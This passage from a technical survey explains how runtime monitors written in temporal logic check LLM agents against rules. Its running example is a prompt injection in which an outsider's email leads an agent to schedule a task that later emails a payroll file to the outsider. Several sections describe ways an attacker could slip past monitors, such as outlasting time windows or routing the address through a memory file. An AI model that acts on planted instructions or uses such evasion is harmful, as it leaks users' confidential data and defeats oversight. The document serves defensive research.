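Those tests measure how well a model follows a procedure, and a trace could score high despite a serious violation. In the worked example, the weights add up to 46.5 and a rule about a forbidden branch has a weight of 2, so a trace that broke only that rule would score about 0.96. The warning mode also lets a blocked call through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. This design is reasonable for a benchmark but unsuitable for preventing a payroll leak.

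### Contracts between agent and environment

A rule about an agent often depends on things the agent doesn't control. Xiao and colleagues separate these from the agent's own obligations with assume-guarantee contracts, which engineers already use for physical systems. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent, both written in LTLf. In their refund example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

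The monitor marks a contract as failed if the agent has irreparably broken the guarantee and the assumption could still hold. If the environment has irreparably broken the assumption, the contract becomes idle and the agent is no longer at fault. Until either happens, the contract stays active.

In the payroll example, `send(r)` and `saved_task(r)` depend on the agent, while `untrusted(r)` and `confirmed(r)` depend on the environment. A sensible assumption is that every confirmation comes from the user, and the guarantee is then the linked rule. Assuming that incoming emails contain no hidden instructions would be a mistake, because the outsider's email would break that assumption at event 3 and a later review of the trace would not count the leak as the agent's failure. An online monitor could withhold the outsider's email for breaking the assumption, but only if some program had recognised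 the hidden instruction.

The logic inside these contracts remains propositional. To compare two addresses, the software stores the first address under a named key, and a separate test checks whether a later argument matches it. The formula receives only the result, true or false. This keeps the formulas simple enough to analyze automatically, but it moves part of the rule into code that the logic doesn't cover.

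### What the logics cannot express

Pierre Wolper showed in the early 1980s that LTL cannot require a condition to hold at every second event while leaving the others free. More generally, it cannot count modulo a number. It can express "at most three emails since the last approval", because the count restarts at each approval, but not "every fourth email, counted from the first, needs a new approval". Plain LTL also has no arithmetic, so it cannot limit the share of this month's emails that go outside the company. Kekatos and colleagues describe TeSSLa and RTLola, two languages for monitoring data streams, as strong on numerical calculations but weaker at matching arbitrary strings such as addresses.

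The linked rule works because *r* stays the same from the email to the task to the recipient field. In a chain of copies, the file changes at each step. For example, an agent might copy the payroll file into a report, copy the report into a summary and send the summary. A rule would have to define a file as confidential if the agent copied it from a confidential file. This definition refers to itself, and *SoK* notes that standard MFOTL has no construct for such recursive definitions. *SoK* uses an extension in VeriMon, a monitor with a formally verified algorithm, for two of its attack patterns. It leaves open whether realistic attacks require recursion and whether monitors can handle the extra computation.

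These logics cannot express intent, or the meaning of free text that another program has not labelled. In one attack collection that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, about 29% of the cases were harmful only because of what the text meant. The logics also cannot express rules that compare two traces, such as a rule that an outsider's email must not affect where the agent sends files.

### Rules from experts, policies and examples

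Elkoussy and Perez write their rules directly in terms of tools and arguments. For their benchmark, a program could generate the rules from correct runs, but they expect domain experts to write them in real use. They don't settle how people would cope with the work or what would happen if a procedure were wrong.

Rules can be derived from the written policies that many organisations already have. Xiao and colleagues use a language model to turn each policy sentence into a formula with placeholders, and a fixed program then matches the placeholders to tests on tool calls. People inspected the rules before the experiments, so the reliability of a fully automatic process is untested. Some sentences cannot be translated into usable rules. The rule library for three customer-service policies contains the 37 rules that depend only on tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and omits those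 that need facts from the company's database.

Missing rules may matter more than misread events. In a separate test on 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, Xiao and colleagues corrected the monitor's reading of the most influential statement, but the share of unsafe runs caught rose only from 75.1% to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the rule library.

Even a careful translation can change a policy, so a monitor that enforces the formula perfectly can still depart from the policy. Kamath and colleagues quote a shop policy that requires the agent to identify a customer by email, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. Their formula for opening an order is stricter. It accepts only the lookup by email, so it would block a customer who had correctly given a name and postcode. Another policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their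 formula for this one is looser, because it accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" without checking that the card exists.

### How accurately language models translate rules

A translation of a rule into temporal logic can be syntactically valid and still have the wrong meaning. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) counts a translation as correct only if exactly the same traces satisfy it and the reference formula, so a correct translation can look different from the reference.

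*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models produce valid LTL syntax more than 90% of the time, but it found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the system's formulas were valid, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given five examples, got the meaning right 15.4% of the time on the same test. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes an attempt to improve small models with grammar restrictions and relevant examples. For Mistral-7B, the full method raised valid syntax from 10.0% to 92.8%, but correct meaning only from 7.1% to 38.5%.

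*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 aerospace requirements without giving it examples, and the model translated 49 correctly. In one requirement, it treated "unless" as a simple negation when the sentence meant "until a condition occurs". A model could make the same mistake with an agent rule such as "never send payroll data unless the user approves".

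Models also have to connect the words of a policy to the right events. *GinSign* (2025) measures this step separately and reports that an earlier system, Lang2LTL, arranged the temporal operators correctly in every formula in three test domains. When each statement also had to refer to the right object or action, Lang2LTL's accuracy fell to 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue, and 38.8% for a warehouse. For the payroll rule, this step would include deciding which tool calls count as sending a file and which messages count as confirming an address.

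Most of these figures come from older models, and newer ones do better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (August 2026), current models reached or approached perfect scores on most requirements with only a few examples in the prompt, though they often needed more than one attempt. They did best when a sentence had a clear trigger, response and time scope. Errors persisted on particular requirements, including one where several models reversed an if-then condition. Human difficulty ratings did not always predict which requirements the models would struggle with.

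Better models will probably remove many of these errors, but vague policies will still cause problems. "The user must approve new recipients" doesn't specify whether a request at event 1 counts as approval, or how long approval lasts. A model can only guess or request clarification.

### How people misread temporal formulas

People who write or check the rules make mistakes too. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), the first study of misconceptions about LTL, examined researchers and learners in four rounds over two years. Participants translated between formulas and English in both directions and judged whether particular traces satisfied a formula. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to LTLf and catalogued errors.

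A quiz question by Greenman and colleagues uses the formula "eventually red and eventually green", which requires both colours but in any order. Similarly, if the payroll rule is written as "once `untrusted(r)` and once `saved_task(r)`", it holds even when the address first appears in an email long after the agent saved the task, although the wording suggests a sequence.

People also often misread "x until y" as requiring x to become false when y becomes true, as Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Eventually, Understanding*. Under this misreading, "no email until the user approves" would require the agent to send an email at the moment of approval.

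Beginners' mistakes often make a rule too permissive. *Right or Wrong* (2024) analysed novices' answers to exercises in several logics and found that only 37% were correct even in relational logic, where they did best. About 7% of answers were purely too permissive in the simpler logics, compared with about 15% in first-order and temporal logic. Such mistakes are more dangerous in a monitor than overly strict rules, which users soon complain about, because a missed violation raises no alert.

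*Maris* (2025), a specialist paper that uses MFOTL for privacy policies in multi-agent systems, mistakenly swaps the two conditions when it explains "φ since ψ". If a developer made the same swap in the linked rule, the "since" part would be true whenever the current event was not a confirmation. The monitor would then flag every email with a confidential file, including the one in the harmless twin.

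Kekatos and colleagues write their payee rule as "always, for every payee" followed by the violation condition. Read literally, the rule requires a transfer to every payee at every event, but their text makes the intended meaning clear.

A formula from Xiao and colleagues is closer to the payroll case. They describe it as requiring a new confirmation before the agent sends anything after reading untrusted content. The formula is:

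```
(not send until confirm) or always not send
```

The formula omits the untrusted content, so it allows a send when the user confirms something first and the agent then reads a malicious email before sending a file. It also blocks an unconfirmed send when the agent has read nothing untrusted. Xiao and colleagues tested the formula on a short violating trace and a compliant one, and it gave the expected verdict on both. A read of untrusted content followed by an unconfirmed send would violate both the formula and the English rule, so a test on such a trace would not reveal the difference between them.

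### Checking a rule before use

Xiao and colleagues translate each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. This could reveal a missing condition if the new sentence follows the formula closely and the reviewer compares it with the policy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* also recommends tools that ask the author to resolve ambiguities during translation. It says that nobody has yet found a way to prove the translation correct.

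A program can catch some defective formulas by testing whether any trace satisfies the rule and whether any trace violates it. In the *NeuroNL2LTL* experiment, 86.2% of the outputs were valid and passed both tests, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. At least 58% of all the outputs therefore passed the tests but had the wrong meaning.

Rules in a library can also contradict each other. Xiao and colleagues test whether one trace could satisfy all the assumptions and guarantees together, and if none can, they search for the smallest sets of rules that conflict. As they describe it, the test would miss some conditional conflicts. Suppose one rule says that the agent's next action after saving a task must be to message the user, and another says it must be to write a log entry. An agent that never saves a task satisfies both rules, so the test finds no conflict, but an agent that does save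 one cannot comply. A separate check could consider only traces in which the agent saves a task and look for a continuation that satisfies both rules.

Variables make this analysis harder. *SoK* notes that satisfiability is undecidable for first-order temporal logic, so no program can find every contradiction between arbitrary rules of this kind. The variable *r* makes the linked payroll rule more precise, but there is no general guarantee that automatic analysis can determine whether rules with such variables contradict each other.

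Example traces can reveal errors that the other checks miss. The harmful run and its twin don't distinguish the linked rule from the triggering rule, so the rule's author also needs a trace in which the user approves the address before the malicious email arrives. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) automates the search for questions whose answers narrow down which rule the author wants. Its experiments did not include human users or mistaken answers.

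## How does a monitor compute its verdict as the trace grows?

Once the linked payroll rule is written and checked, a developer needs a program to evaluate it while the agent runs. The monitor could save the whole trace and reread it after every event, but each check would take longer than the last. *Computer Says No* (Francalanza and Cini, 2020) argues that a monitor should reuse its earlier analysis instead of starting again, and that it should never withdraw a verdict. If the agent waits for the monitor before each action, the analysis of each event must also be guaranteed to finish. Monitors for rules about the past can meet all these requirements while storing very little information.

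### Looking one event back

The value of "since" at an event depends only on that event and on the value one event earlier. The same is true of "once":

```
A since B, now  =  B now, or (A now, and A since B one event earlier)
once B, now     =  B now, or once B one event earlier
```

Havelund and Rosu generate monitors from equations like these. The monitor keeps two rows of bits, one for the previous event and one for the current event, and doesn't need the rest of the trace. Each row has a bit for every subformula, meaning every part of the rule that is itself a formula. When an event arrives, the monitor fills in the current row, from the smallest subformulas to the whole rule. If the whole rule is false, it reports a violation. Either way, it then copies the current row over the previous one.

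The monitor needs to keep only one bit per temporal operator from the previous row, because only those operators use earlier values. In an example with nine subformulas, Havelund and Rosu carry over only three bits. The first payroll rule, "always (send implies once approved)", needs a single bit that records whether the user has approved anything so far. Checking that bit takes the same time however long ago the user gave approval.

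The first event has no predecessor, so the monitor needs a starting value. "Since" starts out false unless its second condition holds at the first event. A monitor installed after the agent had saved a malicious task would therefore have no record of the task.

### A table of recipients

When a rule has variables, a single bit is not enough, because the rule can be true of one address and false of another. In *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, Havelund, Peled and Ulus replace each bit with the set of values that make the subformula true. In the recurrence, "or" becomes set union and "and" becomes set intersection.

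The linked payroll rule needs two stored sets. "Untrusted" contains every address that has appeared in text from someone other than the user. "Pending" contains the addresses that the agent saved in a task after they had appeared in untrusted text, and that the user has not confirmed since. After each event, the monitor updates them as follows:

```
Untrusted = old Untrusted, plus any address in new untrusted text
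Pending   = old Pending, minus any address the user now confirms,
            plus any address the agent now saves that is in Untrusted
```

If the agent sends a confidential file to an address in Pending, the monitor reports a violation. The table shows the calculation for the harmful trace, leaving out four events that change neither set.

| Event | What happens | Untrusted | Pending | Verdict |
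|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a summary of the inbox. | empty | empty | undecided |
| 3 | The inbox includes an outsider's email naming *r*. | *r* | empty | undecided |
| 4 | The agent saves a task naming *r*. | *r* | *r* | undecided |
| 6 | The user asks to move a meeting. | *r* | *r* | undecided |
| 8 | The scheduler wakes the agent. | *r* | *r* | undecided |
| 10 | The task file lists *r*. | *r* | *r* | undecided |
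| 11 | The agent opens the payroll file. | *r* | *r* | undecided |
| 12 | The agent emails the payroll file to *r*. | *r* | *r* | violated |

At event 12 the monitor only has to look up one address, if the software has kept both sets between sessions. If the user had confirmed *r* at event 6, the monitor would have removed it from Pending and let the email pass. But *r* would have stayed in Untrusted, because a "once" formula stays true after it first becomes true. Saving another task with the same address would therefore have put *r* back in Pending.

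In the harmless twin, *r* comes from the user, so Untrusted is empty when the agent saves the task at event 4. Pending therefore stays empty and the monitor finds no match at event 12, even if a labelling program adds *r* to Untrusted at event 10.

A match identifies the recipient but not the step that planted the address. Francalanza and Cini point out that an engineer given both the verdict and the whole trace must still work out the cause. The monitor could store each address with the number of the event that saved it, then report event 4 together with event 12.

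Negation makes sets harder to store because "not confirmed" is true of every address except the few the user has confirmed. The version of MonPoly that uses finite tables therefore restricts negation. The linked rule fits this restriction because the monitor only subtracts confirmed addresses from a finite set. DejaVu, which Havelund and colleagues built, allows negation anywhere. It numbers values in order of appearance and represents each set as a binary decision diagram, a compressed flowchart of yes-or-no questions about a number's binary digits. Unused numbers stand for all the values that have not appeared yet, so DejaVu can negate a set by swapping the "yes" and "no" endings.

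These differences mostly affect speed. Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly, DejaVu and VeriMon to check the same untimed rules on 483 recorded attacks, and all three tools flagged the same cases.

### Automata for future-time rules

The forward-looking version of the payroll rule uses "until", whose value can depend on future events. One solution is to compile the rule into a deterministic finite automaton before the agent starts. An automaton is a fixed set of states, with instructions for moving between them after each event.

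For one address, the payroll rule needs four states:

1. The address has not appeared in untrusted text.
2. It has appeared, but no task is waiting for confirmation.
3. The agent has saved a task naming it, and the user has not confirmed it since.
4. The agent has broken the rule.

The automaton moves to state 2 at event 3 of the harmful trace, to state 3 at event 4 and to state 4 at event 12. A confirmation moves it from state 3 back to state 2. The software can run a separate copy of the automaton for each address, and each copy only has to store its current state.

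The payroll automaton has few states, but the number can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of size *n*. For *n* = 5, that is more than four billion states. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, tested the method on large formulas combining many constraints derived from business-process logs. It finished 2,621 of 3,637 cases within three minutes each, and nearly all the failures occurred while the program was still building the automaton.

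### Rewriting the rule after each event

The other method, called progression, replaces the formula after each event with whatever remains to be satisfied. Take the part of the payroll rule that applies once the agent has saved the task:

```
(not send until confirmed) or always not send
```

If the next event is neither a confirmation nor a send, the formula stays the same. A confirmation turns it into "true", and an unconfirmed send turns it into "false". In the harmful trace, this requirement enters the remaining formula at event 4 and turns false at event 12. The requirement carries the same information as the entry for *r* in Pending.

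Rewriting can double the formula's size at every event unless the monitor simplifies it. *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring* (Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues) converts each result into a standard form in which duplicates cancel. For a formula of initial size *n*, this limits the stored formula to about *n* × 2ⁿ and the time per event to about *n*² × 2²ⁿ. Both limits are exponential in *n*, but they don't depend on the length of the trace.

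Winkler and colleagues tested progression and an automaton on 3,637 business-process cases. Progression finished 3,535 of them, but the automaton was about twice as fast on cases where both methods succeeded. A combined version, which finished 3,577 cases, starts with progression while it builds the automaton in the background, then switches once the automaton is ready.

Agent monitors can often avoid such large formulas by checking each rule separately, as Xiao and colleagues do. Their monitor also uses progression, although their method can be described in terms of automata. It reports a permanent violation when the remaining formula simplifies to "false", which can happen after the rule has already become impossible to satisfy. For example, no trace can satisfy a badly written rule that requires the agent to send a report eventually and also never to send one, but simplification alone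 may not reveal the contradiction. Winkler and colleagues check after each event whether any continuation could still satisfy the formula, and these checks take 62% of their monitor's time on average. The payroll rule is a safety property, so the monitor can detect a violation without this check.

*Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) avoids the automaton in a different way, by evaluating the formula directly on the trace so far. This works for safety rules and for rules whose satisfaction always shows in some finite part of the trace. The evaluation takes time polynomial in the sizes of the formula and the trace, so a long formula no longer causes an exponential increase. But a monitor that repeated the whole evaluation after every event would become slower as the trace grew over months of use.

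Rules that compare numbers across events, such as one requiring each refund to be smaller than the one before, are harder to monitor. Winkler and colleagues note that monitoring is undecidable for their logic with arithmetic, so no method can always finish. In a small test of 36 cases, progression finished 32 and the automaton method finished 19. Xiao and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using their separate counters.

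### How long a check takes

For current agents, computing the verdict adds almost no delay. On AgentDojo, a collection of prompt-injection tests, Xiao and colleagues' monitor added 0.16 milliseconds per tool call on a laptop. They put a classifier at about 50 milliseconds and a filter based on a language model at about 500. With 38 to 65 contracts loaded for customer-service tasks, the median check took 0.097 milliseconds, and 99% of checks took no more than 0.272.

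The median customer-service task still took 0.135 seconds longer with the monitor. Each check takes about a tenth of a millisecond, so the checks can explain only a small part of this delay. The rest probably came from the agent taking extra steps after the monitor blocked a call. Having a second language model judge each call added 1.34 seconds per task.

These tests used short runs, so they don't show how a monitor performs after months of collecting data. Xiao and colleagues report that progression takes the same amount of computation per event however long the trace is. But their AgentDojo rules also check whether a recipient appeared in an earlier tool result, and that search could take more computation as the agent's history grows.

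In 2017, Havelund and colleagues tested the monitors MonPoly and DejaVu with larger amounts of stored data, using traces designed to fill the monitors' tables before querying them. One rule allowed access to a file only while the user was logged in and the file was open. When the trace grew from about 11,000 to 110,000 events, MonPoly's total time rose from 1.9 to 242 seconds. At 1.1 million events, MonPoly took 16 hours and DejaVu took 37 seconds. Even then, MonPoly averaged only 53 milliseconds per event. An agent that produced one event every ten seconds, day and night, would take about four months to produce 1.1 million events.

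Rules that relate several values can take much more time and memory to check, because the monitor may have to store combinations of those values. MonPoly took 19 minutes to check a rule about the order of items in a queue against about 10,000 events, and DejaVu stopped with an error. A payroll rule that linked every file to every possible recipient could cause similar problems.

### Remembering over a long gap

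A "once" condition without a time limit makes the table grow for as long as new values arrive. For the linked rule, the monitor has to keep every address from every untrusted text, since the agent might save any of them later. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) presents a monitor whose memory use, under certain restrictions, is at most polynomial in the amount of distinct data seen so far. That monitor discards whatever it no longer needs for current or future verdicts, but with an unlimited "once" it may still need any of the addresses.

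If the monitor stores only addresses, this growth is probably manageable. If an agent's mail contained 1,000 new addresses a day and each took 50 bytes, the list would reach about 18 megabytes after a year. Storing every filename, identifier and copied passage would take far more space.

A time window limits the table's size by letting old entries expire. But if the monitor keeps addresses in Pending for only three days and the agent saves the payroll task on a Tuesday, *r* is gone by the time the task runs the following Monday, and the monitor reports nothing. An attacker who can choose the date of a scheduled task can outlast any fixed window. The delay may also do little to weaken the attack, since Xu and colleagues found no measurable decay in planted instructions over five rounds.

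Limiting Untrusted would be better than limiting Pending. Untrusted grows with every incoming message, while Pending contains only addresses from saved tasks and should stay small. In the payroll example, the agent saves the task immediately after reading the email, so even a one-day window on Untrusted would catch the attack. But the attacker could have the agent put the address in a memory file first and create the task two weeks later. The monitor would then miss the leak unless it also treated the text in the memory file as untrusted.

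Time limits are safer for approvals than for records of untrusted text. An expired approval makes the agent ask again, which may be inconvenient but doesn't let a forbidden action through. But once a record of untrusted text expires, the monitor starts allowing actions it would previously have flagged.

The monitor could instead remove an entry from Pending once its task no longer exists. The developer would add "and the agent has not deleted the task" to the left side of "since", so the table would grow with the number of unconfirmed tasks that still exist, not with how long the agent has run. Each entry would have to identify the task as well as the address. Otherwise, an attacker could plant two tasks naming *r* and have the agent delete one, which would clear the address while the other task was still waiting to run.

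## Which rules can a monitor never settle from an unfinished trace?

A monitor for the linked payroll rule needs little memory, but it reports nothing until event 12, when the agent emails the payroll file. A faster algorithm would not produce the verdict sooner, because at event 4 the trace doesn't yet contain enough information to settle the rule. For some other rules, no finite trace ever contains enough.

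### Good and bad prefixes

A prefix is an opening stretch of a trace. In 2001, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi introduced the terms "bad prefix", for a prefix whose every continuation breaks the rule, and "good prefix", for one whose every continuation satisfies it. If the rule is that the agent never sends the payroll file to an unapproved address, the harmful trace becomes a bad prefix at event 12 and remains one whatever the agent does next.

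Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts: "violated" for a bad prefix, "satisfied" for a good prefix and "undecided" for any other trace. They consider two verdicts misleading because a monitor also needs to distinguish a rule the system has permanently satisfied from one it could still break. Similarly, Ferrando points out that if a monitor checks an agent's trace only for bad prefixes, finding none doesn't mean the agent has satisfied the rule.

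The continuations include every sequence of events the monitor could observe, however unlikely. The monitor treats the agent as a black box, so a future in which the agent deletes its own malicious task counts as much as one in which it carries the task out.

### Four rules about harm and reporting

In the table, `harm` means the agent sends a confidential file to an unapproved address, `saved` means it saves a standing task, and `told` means it tells the user which tasks it has saved. The two traces in the running example differ on `told`, because the agent confirms the weekly task at event 5 of the harmless twin but never mentions the task in the harmful trace.

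| Rule | Formula | Bad prefixes | Good prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm never happens. | `always not harm` | Any trace that contains harm | None |
| Harm eventually happens. | `eventually harm` | None | Any trace that contains harm |
| The agent eventually reports every task it saves. | `always (saved implies eventually told)` | None | None |
| The agent reports every task within 24 hours. | `always (saved implies eventually[0h, 24h] told)` | Any trace in which more than 24 hours pass after a save without a report | None |

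"Harm never happens" is a safety property. Its negation, "harm eventually happens", is a co-safety property, which means that any trace satisfying it has a finite prefix that proves it. Monitors for both rules give a final verdict at the first harmful event, so a developer gains nothing by checking the second rule instead of the first.

The reporting rule without a deadline never gets a final verdict. After any finite trace, the agent could tell the user about all its tasks and never save another, which would satisfy the rule. It could also save one more task and never mention it, which would break the rule. No prefix is therefore good or bad. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analyse "every request is finally acknowledged" in the same way and note that such rules are common in practice. In the payroll example, the agent could leak the file without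 having broken the reporting rule, because it might still report the task a year later.

A deadline solves this problem. If session 1 takes place on a Thursday, the 24 hours run out on Friday, three days before the Monday leak. But the monitor only reacts to events, so if the trace contains none between Thursday and Monday, it can't detect on Friday that the deadline has passed. Henzinger and Saraç mention real-time monitors that can rely on an endless series of clock ticks in *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, and an agent's software could add similar events to the trace.

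A rule can also use the end of the session as its deadline, as Xiao and colleagues do. The harmful trace would then fail the reporting rule when session 1 ends, while the twin would pass. But their online monitor blocks a call only when the agent has permanently broken a rule or the environment has permanently broken an assumption. A late report therefore doesn't trigger a block, and the failure appears only when someone evaluates the finished session. Xiao and colleagues prove that the online and offline verdicts agree on a violation if the agent's obligation is a safety property and the environment has met the contract's assumption.

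The rule with a deadline would catch the payroll task well before the leak, but an attacker could get around it by having the agent mention the task in bland terms. A monitor would also need another component to recognise the report in the agent's free text.

### Which rules are monitorable

Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks gave the first formal definition of monitorability in 2006. A rule is monitorable after a given trace if some finite continuation leads to a final verdict. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no finite continuation leads to a final verdict, and they call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes.

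For the reporting rule without a deadline, even the empty trace is ugly. Other rules become impossible to settle partway through. One such rule requires an agent's first event to be a login and then requires the agent to keep checking in with the user forever. It has the same form as an example in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010). The monitor reports a violation immediately if the first event isn't a login, but after a login it can never reach a final verdict.

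People write many rules that a monitor can never settle from an unfinished trace. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a published collection of specifications. For 43 of them (44 according to a later passage in their paper), the monitor had a single state and always returned "undecided".

A rule can be monitorable even if some violations never produce a verdict. Bauer and colleagues show this with a formula of the following form:

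```
((supervised or unsupervised) until signed_off) or always supervised
```

This rule requires the agent either to work, with or without supervision, until the user signs off, or to work under supervision forever. An agent that works unsupervised forever without a sign-off breaks the rule, but no finite part of its trace proves the violation, because the user could always sign off next. The rule is still monitorable, because a sign-off would settle it, and so would an event at which the agent was doing neither kind of work and the user had not signed off.

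The example shows that monitorable rules include more than safety and co-safety properties, contrary to what Bauer and colleagues call a popular belief. Safety properties are more useful for preventing harm, though, because every violation eventually produces a bad prefix. If a rule is monitorable but not a safety property, the monitor may stay undecided forever while the agent violates it.

Developers can test whether an LTL rule is monitorable before they deploy it. Bauer proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so the test can be slow on long formulas. He also proved that no simple check of a formula's syntax can replace the test. But he showed that combining monitorable rules with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another monitorable rule. Developers can skip the test if they combine only safety and co-safety properties in this way, which are all monitorable.

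### The earliest possible verdict

These definitions determine when a monitor can first report the payroll leak. For the rule "harm never happens", the argument has five steps:

1. A monitor should report a violation only on a bad prefix, after which every continuation breaks the rule.
2. At event 4 the agent has saved the task, but no harm has happened yet. The trace is therefore a bad prefix only if every continuation contains harm.
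3. Some continuations contain no harm. For example, the user might delete the task, or the agent might read it on Monday and decline to carry it out.
4. The correct verdict at event 4 is therefore "undecided". It remains so through event 11, when the agent has opened the payroll file but not sent it.
5. At event 12 the agent sends the file. No continuation can undo this, so the verdict becomes "violated".

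The argument relies on two principles that Bauer and colleagues propose for any logic used in runtime verification. Impartiality means that the monitor gives no final verdict while some continuation could still lead to a different one. Anticipation means that it gives the final verdict as soon as every continuation would lead to the same one. Together they require the monitor to report a violation on the shortest bad prefix. If it reported "violated" at event 4, the agent's later behaviour could prove it wrong.

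Mentioning the planting step in the rule doesn't necessarily change the timing. Consider the rule "the agent never saves a task and then causes harm":

```
always (saved implies always not harm)
```

The formula starts from the save, but a trace becomes a bad prefix only when harm happens. The linked payroll rule also remains undecided from event 4 to event 11, because the user could confirm *r* before the email.

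A monitor can still warn someone without giving a final verdict. It could show the user the list of unconfirmed addresses, which has included *r* since event 4. This would be useful, but *r* would also be on the list in the case where the accountant emails to request the file and the user agrees. So the warning means that harm is possible and someone should check.

A developer who wants a final verdict at event 4 can forbid the planting step itself. Saving an address from untrusted text then violates the planting rule, so the trace is a bad prefix whatever happens later. Similarly, the reporting rule with a deadline is violated if the agent doesn't report a saved task in time. The monitor can apply these rules without establishing that harm will follow, but the developer has to decide whether the early act is unacceptable in itself, even when the task is legitimate.

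### A scheduler that almost never fails

The other way to get an earlier verdict is to assume something about the system that rules out the harmless continuations. Henzinger and Saraç define verdicts over only the continuations that the assumption allows, so the monitor reports a violation if all of them break the rule.

A scheduler seems to provide a good assumption. Suppose it runs 9,999 of every 10,000 saved tasks on time. This doesn't change the verdict at event 4, because the three-valued logic ignores probability and a single possible failure is enough to leave the rule undecided. The developer could instead assume that the scheduler never fails, which is nearly true. But several harmless continuations would remain:

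- The user deletes the task before Monday.
- The agent reads the task and declines to carry it out, or concludes that it has already done the job.
- The email tool rejects the message.
- The user approves *r* before the agent sends the file, so the email no longer counts as harm.

The developer could rule out the second possibility only by assuming that the agent obeys every saved task. Xu and colleagues found that most planted scheduled tasks triggered, but not all of them did for every model. The fourth is even harder to rule out. If a monitor raises an alarm at event 4, the user can respond by approving or rejecting the address, so it would make little sense to assume that the user never will.

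An assumption works better if neither the model nor a person can intervene between the two steps. Suppose the agent uses a "send later" tool at event 4 to hand the payroll email to a mail server that always delivers and doesn't allow cancellation. Suppose also that approval has to come before the agent uses the tool. Every continuation then contains the leak, so the monitor can report a violation at event 4. But the developer could get the same result by treating the call to the tool as the act of sending, since that call is now the agent's last chance to refrain.

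An early verdict is only as reliable as its assumption. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2021) note that a monitor can also check whether the trace obeys the assumption. If the assumption was that the mail server would send the email by nine o'clock on Monday, and it didn't, the monitor can detect the failure, but only after raising the alarm. If the assumption was only that the server would eventually send the email, no finite trace can disprove that assumption. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to continuous time and to systems the monitor can only partly observe.

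Assumptions can also make an unmonitorable rule monitorable. Henzinger and Saraç consider the rule that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement. They assume that if a second request arrives before the system acknowledges the first, the system will never acknowledge anything again. Two requests in a row then prove a violation. For the reporting rule, the equivalent assumption is that an agent which saves two tasks without mentioning the first will never report another task, which is hard to believe of a real agent.

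They also show how to construct such an assumption for every rule, so the existence of a suitable assumption is not evidence that monitoring will work. The developer still has to establish that the assumption holds for the system.

A stronger assumption can make a monitorable rule unmonitorable. For example, a rule might have two parts, that the agent never emails the payroll file and that it eventually goes idle forever. This rule is monitorable because a payroll email at any time would break it. But if the developer assumes that a filter blocks every such email, the first part can no longer fail, and no finite trace can settle the second. Henzinger and Saraç give an abstract example with the same structure.

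### Graded verdicts

Another response is RV-LTL, a four-valued logic proposed by Bauer and colleagues. It keeps the two final verdicts and replaces "undecided" with the more informative "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated". The monitor chooses between these two by evaluating the rule as if the trace had ended at the current event. The table applies RV-LTL to the running example, using the reporting rule without a deadline.

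| After event | "Harm never happens", harmful trace | Reporting rule, harmful trace | Reporting rule, harmless twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | presumably satisfied | presumably satisfied | presumably satisfied |
| 4 | presumably satisfied | presumably violated | presumably violated |
| 5 | presumably satisfied | presumably violated | presumably satisfied |
| 11 | presumably satisfied | presumably violated | presumably satisfied |
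| 12 | violated | presumably violated | presumably satisfied |

The extra verdicts make the reporting rule useful. They differ between the two traces from event 5 onwards, even though neither trace ever gets a final verdict. A developer could have the software remind the agent to report its tasks whenever the verdict stays at "presumably violated" for too long.

For the rule "harm never happens", the extra verdicts are misleading. One event before the leak, the verdict is still "presumably satisfied", which sounds more reassuring than "undecided" but means only that no harm has happened so far. Estimating the probability of later harm would require a model of how the agent tends to behave.

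Xiao and colleagues use a similar four-valued logic for agents. Their contracts remain active under both provisional verdicts, so an active contract may still contain an unmet obligation.

Graded verdicts also affect which rules count as monitorable. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2010) propose an alternative definition of monitorability that depends on which verdicts the monitor can give. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) mentions two stricter definitions. One requires that a final verdict of "violated" be reachable from every trace, and the other requires the same of "satisfied". "Harm never happens" meets only the first requirement, and "harm eventually happens" meets only the second. Event 4 is not a bad prefix for "harm never happens" under any of these definitions.

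### Rules that compare traces

Each rule so far is true or false of a single trace. An investigator of the payroll leak might also ask whether the agent would have sent the file if the outsider had not emailed. The answer depends on what the agent does in another run, so even a complete trace cannot settle it.

For example, one agent might send the payroll file to *r* every Monday whatever its inbox contains, perhaps because of a faulty default setting. Another might do so only when an email tells it to. Both could produce the same harmful trace, even though the planted text changes only the second agent's behavior. A monitor that sees only this trace cannot tell the two agents apart.

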